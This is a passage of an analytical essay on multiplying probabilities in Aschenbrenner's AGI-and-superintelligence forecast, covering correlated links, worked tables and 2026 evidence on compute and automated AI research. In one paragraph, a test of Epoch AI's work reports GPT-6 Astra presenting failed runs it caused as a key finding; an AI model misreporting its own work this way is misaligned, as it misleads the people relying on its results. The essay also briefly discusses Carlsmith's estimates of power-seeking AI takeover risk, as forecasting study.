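Aschenbrenner gave the first premise a 25% probability, but three years later he forecast AGI by 2027 and superintelligence for 2030. The AGI forecast is not directly comparable with the 25%, because he told Open Philanthropy that he expected human-level AI to come well before systems with this kind of long-range planning. But superintelligence would almost certainly satisfy the first premise, so his views must have changed a great deal.

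He also found the later steps awkward because he thought AI systems with only slightly wrong goals might take control without doing much harm, and it was unclear which step should account for that. He counted mainly the catastrophic cases in the fifth step, and wrote that he would have given the sixth a lower number if he had counted the milder ones too. His 20% and Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step are therefore probabilities of slightly different events.

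Other reviewers thought the form of the argument made the risk look too small. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He thought it might be more natural to list the many ways things could go wrong. Another reviewer, whose figures for the six premises multiplied to 30%, suggested starting from what safety would require. Humanity is safe only if the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system, however many companies and governments can build one.

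In that version, the chain lists the requirements for safety. If there were six, each with an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were met, the chance of safety would be 26% and the chance of catastrophe 74%. These figures are invented, but they look no more extreme than Carlsmith's, and they make catastrophe about 14 times as likely as his do. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other dangers, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. He agreed that it was important to ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys misaligned AI.

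Carlsmith said he would raise his 5% estimate somewhat to cover disasters that did not fit all six premises, and his low and high estimates were about 0.1% and 40%. About a year later he increased his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A reader can check any long multiplication by looking at the probability of the opposite outcome. If her five figures give Aschenbrenner's chain a 3% chance, she must also be 97% sure that at least one link will fail. If she wouldn't bet at those odds, at least one of her figures is probably too low.

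## What changes when the steps share a cause

Suppose a reader gives each of Aschenbrenner's links 50%, multiplies the five figures and gets 3%. A defender of the forecast can reply that she has treated the links like five separate coin tosses, although most of them depend on whether AI keeps improving quickly. This is the correlation objection. Stated in full, it has four premises:

1. The figures she multiplied are marginal probabilities.
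2. The links tend to hold or fail together.
3. When events tend to happen together, the chance of all of them is higher than the product of their marginal probabilities.
4. The difference is large.

Whether the figures are marginal depends on who produced them. A reader who estimated the probability of AGI by assuming that compute grows as forecast has already accounted for the connection between those two links, so the objection does not apply to her AGI figure. Whether the links actually hold or fail together is a factual question, and the answer differs from pair to pair.

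The claim about products is always true of two events. Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship, in which ρ is the correlation between events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √(P(A) × (1 − P(A))) × √(P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

The correlation is 0 if the events are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The two trains in the snow have a correlation of 0.25, which adds 4 percentage points to the 64% joint probability they would have if they were independent.

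With three or more events, the joint probability can be lower than the product of the individual probabilities even if every pair is positively correlated. For example, a chain might have three links and five equally likely futures. In three of the futures exactly two links hold, a different pair each time, and in the other two none does. Each link then holds in 40% of futures, and each pair holds in 20%, which is more than the 16% that independence would give. But all three links never hold together, while independence would give about 6%. The example is contrived, but it shows that a forecaster can't work out the probability of a whole chain from its pairs of links alone.

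A shared cause can also make very little difference to the joint probability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. This would happen only if the range of research tasks AI could perform grew fast enough and the cost of the tasks it could already perform fell fast enough. In 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, the task condition held 85% of the time, the cost condition 56%, and both together 49%. Multiplying 85% by 56% gives 48%, so treating the conditions as independent causes an error of only about one percentage point.

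Yet the two conditions do share a cause, since both are easier to meet if the laboratories achieved their past progress with slower growth in research staff. But past staff growth accounts for only 11% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 45% for the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Tadepalli also drew all the inputs independently, so the simulations leave out any other connection between the two conditions. A common cause makes a large difference only if it strongly affects each link and the forecaster is unsure about it.

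### Four kinds of connection

One link may enable the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives compute growth an 80% chance and AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance, and believes that AGI cannot arrive by then without that growth. AGI by then would imply compute growth, so the chance of both is 50%. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%, which is too low because it counts the reader's doubt about compute twice. If every link in a chain were impossible without the one before, the whole chain would be as likely as its last link. Aschenbrenner's links are less tightly connected than that, since officials could take over the laboratories because of a mistaken belief.

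Links may instead share a cause, as the trains did. If larger models keep getting better, investors have a reason to pay for more computing power, and AI also comes closer to doing a researcher's job.

Enabling links and common causes can produce the same percentages but require different actions. For example, Congress could pay for the missing chips if private investment stopped. If a chip shortage was all that held AI back, the money would bring AGI closer. But if investors left because larger models had stopped improving, the chips would keep the hardware half of link 1 on schedule and do little for link 2.

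In three experiments, Bes, Sloman and colleagues kept the statistical relations among three variables the same and changed only the causal story. Participants judged an event more probable when a causal chain connected it to the evidence than when the two shared a cause. Aschenbrenner's chapters tell a causal story in which each step leads to the next, so readers may think the steps support one another more than they do.

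The third kind of connection between the steps is the forecaster's own view of trends. Aschenbrenner describes his case for AGI by 2027 as "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines". The more a forecaster trusts such lines, the higher the probabilities they will tend to give for compute growth, AGI and the intelligence explosion. A forecaster who is wrong about trends in general will therefore be wrong about several steps in the same direction. Uncertainty about whether to trust trends affects the joint probability in the same way as uncertainty about a common cause in the world.

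Finally, dependence can be negative, which means that success at one step makes another less likely. For example, a very fast intelligence explosion might leave a government too little time to take control.

### Two possible worlds

A small model with invented numbers shows how much a common cause can matter. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the trends behind AI progress will hold for the rest of the decade. If they hold, each of the five links has a 95% chance. If they don't, each has a 30% chance. In either case, the links are independent of each other.

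Each link's marginal probability is the average of 95% and 30%, or 62.5%. Multiplying five of these gives 0.625^5, or 9.5%. But the forecaster never believed that the links were independent overall. To get the true joint probability, she has to work out the chain's chance in each world and then take the average:

½ × 0.95^5 + ½ × 0.30^5 = ½ × 77.4% + ½ × 0.2% = 39%

The answer is four times as high as the naive one, and almost all of it comes from the world where trends hold.

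The chain rule gives the same 39%. The first link has a 62.5% chance. If it holds, that is evidence that trends hold, and raises the chance of that from 50% to 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.625, or 76%. The second link's chance is then 0.76 × 95% + 0.24 × 30%, or about 79%. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Link | Chance that trends hold, given earlier successes | Chance of this link, given earlier successes | Chance of getting this far | Chance of getting this far at 62.5% per link |
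|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 76% | 79% | 50% | 39% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% | 44% | 24% |
| 4 | 97% | 93% | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 39% | 9.5% |

The conditional probabilities rise, as they did in the model of Trump's campaign, because each success is evidence that trends are holding. They rise by less each time, since after three successes the forecaster is 97% sure she is in the good world. They can never pass 95%, because each link fails 5% of the time even in the good world.

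In this model any two links have a correlation of about 0.45, but a weaker correlation can still matter late in a chain. Lin and colleagues show that, for a given correlation between the next link and the success of all the earlier ones, the earlier success changes the next link's probability more when it was less likely. For example, with a correlation of 0.3 and a marginal probability of 62.5% for the next link, the success of the earlier links raises that probability to 74% if they had a 62.5% chance of all holding, and to 85% if they had only a 30% chance.

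The model also applies to disagreements between experts. Suppose one expert gives every link 95% and another gives every link 30%. The first should put the whole chain at 77% and the second at 0.2%. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should average those two chain estimates and get 39%. If she instead averages the experts' figures for each link and then multiplies, she gets 9.5%. A survey that publishes only the average answer for each link therefore doesn't show whether the same people gave the high answers every time, which a reader needs to know to estimate the chain.

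### The limits of the objection

The joint probability of a chain cannot exceed the probability of its least likely step, even if the steps are perfectly correlated. If every step has a probability of 62.5%, correlation can raise the joint probability from 9.5%, its value if the steps are independent, to at most 62.5%.

Conditional probabilities also need no adjustment for correlation, because they already account for it. If a forecaster's conditional figures are 62.5%, 79%, 89%, 93% and 94%, she should multiply them to get 39%. Raising that result because the steps are connected would count the connection twice. To check whether her figure for the explosion is conditional, she can first ask whether it would fall if she learned that AGI would arrive late. If it would, she can then ask whether the figure already assumes that AGI arrives on time.

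According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common cause creates a correlation only if it has some chance of occurring and some chance of not occurring. The next table uses the same 95% and 30% as the two-world model but varies the forecaster's confidence that trends will hold.

| Chance that trends hold | Marginal probability of each link | Product of the five | True joint probability |
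|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 46% | 2% | 20% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 75% | 79% | 30% | 58% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 54% | 70% |
| 100% | 95% | 77% | 77% |

At 25% the naive product is too low by a factor of nine, but at 90% it is too low by less than a quarter. A reader in late 2026 knows much more about compute growth than a reader in June 2024 did. The correlation objection is weaker for her to the extent that the new data have settled which world she is in. If her estimate of the chain has risen a great deal, it is because of those data.

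Correlation makes both successes and failures cluster. In both columns below, each link has a marginal probability of 62.5%, and just over three links hold on average.

| Number of links that hold | Two-world model | Independent links |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 39% | 10% |
| Four | 12% | 29% |
| Three | 8% | 34% |
| Two | 15% | 21% |
| One | 18% | 6% |
| None | 8% | 1% |

All the links are about four times as likely to hold in the two-world model as with independent links, but the chance that at most one holds also rises, from 7% to 26%. Anyone who uses correlation to defend the forecast should therefore lose more confidence after an early failure than someone who treats the links as independent. If compute growth fails in the two-world model, the chance that trends are holding drops from 50% to 7%, and the probability of each later link drops from 62.5% to 34%, whereas it would stay at 62.5%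 if the links were independent.

A smaller setback should also lower the forecaster's estimate. Suppose she picks an early milestone, such as a certain level of programming skill by a certain date. She gives it an 80% chance if trends hold and a 30% chance if they don't, and she learns nothing from it about the links beyond whether trends hold. If AI reaches the milestone, her estimate for the whole chain should rise from 39% to 56%. If AI misses it, her estimate should fall to 17%, even though no link has failed yet. A forecaster who argues that the links tend to succeed or fail together can't consistently treat a missed milestone as a delay that affects nothing else.

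### Which of the five links share a cause

The first three links have the most in common because they all depend on how much more capable AI becomes when developers add computing power and research effort.

In an addendum to the first chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he expects AGI this decade or possibly not for a long time. He estimates that effective compute will grow by more than ten orders of magnitude over the decade, through one-time gains. Companies are moving from million-dollar training runs to clusters that cost $100 billion or more, after which spending can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers are specialising their chips for AI, which they can do only once. The laboratories are hiring much of the available scientific talent. If all this does not produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, it "might be a long way out". On this account, a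 failure at link 2 could mean a delay of decades, which would also rule out superintelligence by 2030.

A single economic shock could also stop all three links. The New Atlantis suggests that only something very large, such as a government break-up of the big technology companies or another Great Depression, would prevent a dramatic increase in AI investment. Either would leave developers with less money for chips and for the experiments that automated researchers would need.

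AGI timing and the explosion also depend on how quickly AI can take over research tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, discusses a model that Davidson published in 2023 to connect the two questions. According to the review, disagreements about the speed of automation largely determine whether someone expects a gradual or sudden transition. The AI Futures Project's simulation also connects the two questions, partly because it uses some of the same assumptions to calculate how much automation speeds up research before and after AI becomes a superhuman programmer.

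Tadepalli's results connect the explosion to link 1. When he sorted his simulations by how quickly AI became more efficient, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth. Efficiency gains make up half of Aschenbrenner's compute link. However, Tadepalli mainly measures the cost of running models, while Aschenbrenner counts the cost of training them. These costs usually fall together, but not always at the same rate.

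Links 4 and 5 are only partly connected to this group. Whether a sensor can find a quiet submarine depends on physics and on what the submarine's owner does to hide it. A state takeover depends on who wins elections, what Congress will pay for and what the courts allow. Faster AI progress would make officials more likely to act, but it would not determine any of these factors.

Rivals can also behave differently from what the technical trends suggest. In 2026, a commenter on *How did Leopold do*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Chinese AI companies had become much more competitive but saw little or no sign of the huge Chinese push that Aschenbrenner expected. The commenter noted that Beijing had discouraged imports of advanced Nvidia chips. If the commenter is right, AI could advance on Aschenbrenner's schedule while one of Washington's main reasons for taking control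 stayed weak.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that authoritarian countries will probably control more of the future if AGI takes longer to arrive. Late AGI could therefore make a long US lead less likely, even if Aschenbrenner is right about what such a lead would be worth.

Some events would affect the two groups of links in opposite directions. A war over Taiwan could make link 1 fail by cutting off most of the world's advanced chips and stopping compute growth. It would also help link 5 succeed, because the US government would have a strong reason to take charge of the remaining supply.

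The next table shows how much the joint probability depends on how the links are grouped. Every link still has an illustrative marginal probability of 62.5%, and a shared cause works as it does in the two-world model.

| What the links share | Joint probability of the chain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% |
| Links 1 to 3 share a cause, and links 4 and 5 are independent | 17% |
| Links 1 to 3 share a cause, and links 4 and 5 share a different one | 22% |
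| All five share one cause | 39% |
| All five always hold or fail together | 62.5% |

The two middle rows (17% and 22%) probably describe Aschenbrenner's chain better than the 39%, though some connection between the technical and political links would raise the figure. On these assumptions, the correlation objection justifies roughly doubling the naive product rather than quadrupling it.

A forecaster could avoid the problem by merging the first three links, compute growth, AGI and the explosion, into one event and estimating its probability directly. But in reply to a similar suggestion in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith warned that leaving a claim undivided may hide how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises so that readers could compare the two versions. Readers of Aschenbrenner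 could likewise make both estimates, and a large gap between them would mean that at least one needs more thought.

### When one link makes another less likely

Several of Aschenbrenner's links may work against one another, although defenders of the forecast usually have positive correlation in mind. Leicht, in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, written soon after the essays came out, argues that a fast explosion makes The Project less likely. Aschenbrenner describes early AGI as fairly easy to control, with failures that do little harm, so it may not frighten Washington into action. Superintelligence would be frightening, but if it arrives within a year of AGI, officials will have too little time to set up a huge national project. The Project therefore depends on officials becoming alarmed while they still have time to act. Leicht points out that chance could easily prevent this,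 for instance if an attack that would have alarmed officials fails, or if other news crowds out a breakthrough.

Aschenbrenner's timetable is a partial answer, since the project starts before the intelligence explosion. He also thinks faster AI development strengthens the case for a project. In the chapter *The Project*, he accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but compares managing an intelligence explosion to fighting a war.

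A fast explosion would therefore give the government more reason to take over but less time to do it. Suppose that in a slow transition, officials have a 50% chance of wanting control and, if they want it, a 90% chance of getting it in time. The chance of a takeover is then 45%. If a fast transition changes these figures to 90% and 40%, the chance falls to 36%. But if officials see the fast transition coming and start early, raising their chance of acting in time to 80%, the chance of a takeover is 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether a fast transition makes a takeover more or less likely can depend on how early officials become convinced.

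Leicht also argues that the prospect of a takeover could make the earlier steps less likely. Investors have less reason to pay for AGI if they expect the government to take it away. This effect does not seem to have been strong so far. The New Atlantis put the investment committed to Stargate, a large American data-centre project, at roughly $100 billion a year. But investors may not expect nationalization, in which case their spending is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected it.

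Company leaders who fear a takeover might also hide their progress. Leicht suggests that they could understate what their models can do, or save up computing power and skip a model generation. AI could then reach links 2 and 3 on schedule without giving officials the gradual warning that Aschenbrenner relies on for link 5.

Visible danger could instead slow AI down. A frightening demonstration might lead to The Project, but it might also lead to strict rules or an agreement among developers to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how laboratories choose between speed and safety. In its main version, the transition takes 18 months at full speed and 69 months when the laboratories coordinate. The probability of catastrophe is 75% when they race and 6% when they coordinate. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the difference in risk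 shows why a government worried about safety might want a slower transition. A transition lasting almost six years could hardly compress a decade of progress into one year.

A state takeover could therefore delay an intelligence explosion if the government set up the project mainly for safety. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which would also reduce its military advantage.

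Belief in link 4 also endangers the links before it, and the risk grows as a rival finds the military argument more convincing. If China's leaders thought that American superintelligence would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a strong reason to sabotage American data centres first. Aschenbrenner expects that the government will have to protect those centres against sabotage or outright attack.

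One negative correlation between steps can cancel most of what positive correlation adds. In the two-world model, the first four links have a 41% chance of all holding. If they do, a takeover has a 94% chance, so the whole chain has a 39% chance. If a fast explosion cut the chance of a takeover to 50%, the chain's probability would fall to 21%. At 25%, it would fall to 10%, about the same as the naive product.

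## Evidence on compute, AGI timing and the intelligence explosion

### Compute growth

Compute growth has gone roughly as Aschenbrenner forecast. The hardware half of link 1 requires a training run of between 8×10^26 and 4×10^27 operations by the end of 2027, a hundred times Epoch AI's range for GPT-4. Leading developers rarely publish these figures now, but a speculative outside estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos model at about 10^27, based on the company's overall supply of computing power. Extrapolating Epoch AI's long-term trend gives about the same figure.

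Mythos came out about three years after GPT-4. If the estimate is right, hardware contributed 1.4 to 2.1 orders of magnitude in that time, or 0.5 to 0.7 a year. Even at the lower rate, the largest training run would exceed 4×10^27 operations before the end of 2027.

The revenue to pay for this growth is also increasing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Link 1 requires computing power to grow by half an OOM, or about 3.2-fold, a year, and revenue has grown at least that fast. Revenue would have to stall badly in 2027 to stop the training runs that companies are already preparing.

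The algorithmic half is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner calculated that the cost of running a model that gets about half the answers right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years. But his figure for training costs is partly based on an Epoch AI estimate that only covers models up to 2023.

Later evidence is indirect. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The rate for models that do not reason this way is 6 points a year. Part of the gain is what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling, which he counts separately from effective compute, so the index cannot confirm that training efficiency kept improving by half an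 OOM a year, though it does make a collapse in algorithmic progress seem unlikely.

A probability of 90% to 95% for link 1 seems reasonable. Much of the remaining doubt is about how to measure algorithmic progress, and the rest is about shocks such as a war over Taiwan in 2027.

### The objections of 2024

Growth in computing power leads to AGI only if larger models can learn to do research. In August 2024 Kannegieter gave reasons to doubt that they would by 2027. He argued that language models match patterns and do not reason. The best score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43%, against a human average of 84%. GPT-4 answered fewer than 10% of arithmetic problems correctly once the numbers reached five digits, and models that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A.

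Kannegieter's other objections concerned data and reliability. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out by about 2028, and copyright lawsuits might remove some of it sooner. Experts never write down much of what they know. An automated researcher that invented even a few of its results and built on them would soon be useless. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate their work by 2060.

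The claim about reasoning has held up least well. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which they could not have done by recalling answers from their training data. The shortage of text has not stopped progress either. Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up by fitting different curves to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Aschenbrenner predicted that laboratories would get round the data shortage by letting models practise on problems, much as a student works through a textbook, and so far he has been right.

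Kannegieter's points about unwritten expertise and reliability have held up better. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Mathematicians can usually find such errors by checking the proof, but a wrong decision about which experiment to run may go unnoticed for months.

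### How much of a researcher's job AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks that staff give them, without anyone stepping in. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Staff may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may explain only part of these increases.

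The average combines very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for running models. Link 2 requires AI to do both kinds of task, along with everything else a researcher does.

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part to automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, sorted the output of the company's agents by type of research work. High-level planning was still a minimal share. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Staff interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind the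 GPT-6 Astra model came from people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

OpenAI's timetable narrowly misses link 2. The company said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline, and that system would still work under human supervision. OpenAI might beat its target, but ambitious software projects more often run late.

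*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how models performed on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October the best two models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to employees. In one task GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher could make the same mistake, but a good one would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

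*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round of tests, held in November. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Epoch AI's staff do not train frontier models, so the tests measure link 2 only indirectly. They still show how far a model with very high benchmark scores can be from doing a job. The best average rose by 17 points between the two rounds, which were less than a month apart.

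### Extrapolating to the end of 2027

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reported that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

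The February and August figures fit very different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches about 93% in December 2027. If the odds of Claude leading a task instead keep growing exponentially at the same rate, the share passes 90% as early as February 2027. Progress could also slow as the easier tasks run out. Even 93% would not meet link 2's strict test, and Anthropic's measure allows human supervision.

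Forecasts for AGI have changed a lot since the survey that Kannegieter cited. In June 2026, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. He used a broader definition that covers 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so his figure for AI research alone might be higher. Mowshowitz thinks research is now speeding up several months ahead of the timetable in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. That scenario was faster than its lead author's median forecast when it came out, so progress that matched it would be strong evidence for early AGI.

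If compute grows as forecast, the chance that link 2 holds is probably between 25% and 40%. The recent trend would justify a higher figure for a looser test, such as AI doing most of the research at one laboratory. But the deadline is only a year away, and the strict test does not allow AI to rely on the judgement that OpenAI's researchers still supply.

### When better AI makes research faster

Aschenbrenner's case for link 3 assumes that 100 million automated researchers, a millionfold increase in research effort, would speed up progress only tenfold. On that assumption, each tenfold increase in effort raises the pace by about 47% (10^(1/6) ≈ 1.47). He considers scarce chips, the difficulty of automating the last tenth of the job, and harder discoveries as possible bottlenecks. He also considers whether algorithms might reach a limit, but replies that after five orders of magnitude of improvement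 in a decade, another five are probably possible.

Whether an initial speed-up grows or fades depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many automated researchers, so research effort also rises tenfold. But the next improvement is usually harder to find. If the next tenfold gain in efficiency needs less than ten times as much research as the last one, it will arrive sooner than the last one did and progress will accelerate, but if it needs more than ten times as much, progress will slow down.

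Algorithmic progress usually runs at half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so one OOM takes 24 months. The table shows how long five OOMs would take if automation makes the first OOM two or ten times as fast. The research requirements are illustrative.

| Research needed for each tenfold gain, compared with the last | Five OOMs, starting at twice the usual pace | Five OOMs, starting at ten times the usual pace |
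|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 23 months | 5 months |
| 10 times as much | 5 years | 12 months |
| 20 times as much | 31 years | 6 years |

Link 3 requires five OOMs in about a year. If automation initially speeds up research tenfold, that happens when research gets harder exactly as fast as the number of researchers grows. A smaller initial speedup can still lead to an explosion if the returns are good. In the top row, the last three of the five OOMs take about five months even when automation at first doubles the pace.

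Nobody knows the true returns, so Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought modelled a range of possibilities in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one, which is close to link 3's test. The AI Futures Project's simulation produced a higher figure than this 20%, at 35%, but used a different definition of a sharp acceleration.

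### Whether chips limit research

The table assumes that ten times as many researchers do ten times as much research, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that the amount of research is proportional to the square root of their product. Ten times as many researchers on the same chips would then do only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as much research. Progress would accelerate only if each tenfold gain in efficiency needed less than 3.2 times as much research as the last.

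Better algorithms might ease this limit by reducing the compute used per experiment, if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the latest ones, experiments will still take a lot of compute, however efficient the algorithms become.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. Its basic model suggests that they can do so fairly easily. A second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that researchers and chips are both essential, so adding researchers alone would soon achieve little. The result depends on which experiments matter, and the data do not settle that.

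In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model after seeing signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The next week, the affected research used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models but 17% more for other models, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. Automated researchers would add more ideas to that queue, although they might also become better at choosing which ones to test.

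Work that AI does poorly could limit progress in the same way. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, analysed what a large rise in code output at Anthropic implies for its researchers' productivity. If coding takes half of their time, and every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. A much larger rise in code output would mean that the other work is not such a strict limit, or that much of the extra code is of little use. One reader suspected the latter, because easier coding lets people test more ideas but doesn't help them think of better ones.

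### The faster pace at Anthropic

The best direct evidence for link 3 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Earlier evidence was much weaker. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

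According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

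METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's faster progress. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this estimate. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check its reasons because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

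A doubling is still far short of link 3, which requires algorithms to provide five OOMs a year, but algorithms may have sped up more than index scores. Suppose index scores rise in step with effective compute, which used to grow by one OOM a year, and hardware still provides half an OOM. If scores now rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute grows by 1.9 OOMs a year, and algorithms provide 1.4 of them, nearly three times their old rate. If scores rise only 1.4 times as fast, the figure for all developers, algorithms provide 0.9 OOMs a year, just under twice their old rate.

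The speed-up can also be compared with Aschenbrenner's allowance for bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day in October, so total labour was nearly seven times the researchers' own. Under that allowance, seven times as much labour should raise the pace by about 38%. METR's estimate for all developers is almost exactly that, and its estimate for Anthropic is much higher. The comparison is rough because it combines data from different companies and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's. Still, it gives no sign that Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up is based on too high a value for extra labour.

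Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of pace plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

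The speed-up surprised many specialists, including the METR team. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise is a reason to doubt confident claims that bottlenecks will soon stop the process, and a weaker reason to trust an extrapolation from about a year of data.

### Strong models without clear acceleration

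Public models alone do not clearly show the same change. Mowshowitz notes that without Anthropic's unreleased models, one could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Epoch AI's index had risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024. Extending that line gives a best score of about 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which put it about six months ahead of the trend. This could be the start of an acceleration or another single jump.

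Reasoning models had already more than doubled the pace of progress on the index before AI did much research. Because that acceleration came mainly from a new way of training and using models, it supports Aschenbrenner's claim that large algorithmic gains were still available, but it is poor evidence that AI improves itself. The mathematical results are also limited evidence of self-improvement. They show that AI can do very hard intellectual work when a proof can be checked, but AI research also depends on slow experiments and on choices whose value may become clear only after a large training run.

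METR's result bears on all three links, so a reader can easily count it too many times. Faster algorithmic progress supports link 1, brings AGI closer, and may be the beginning of an intelligence explosion. But her estimate for link 3 already assumes that AGI arrives by the end of 2027. In most futures where that happens, AI would already have been speeding up research in 2026, so the doubled pace should change her estimate for link 2 more than her estimate for link 3. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is more informative about link 3, because a shortage of chips could still delay an explosion after AGI arrives on time.

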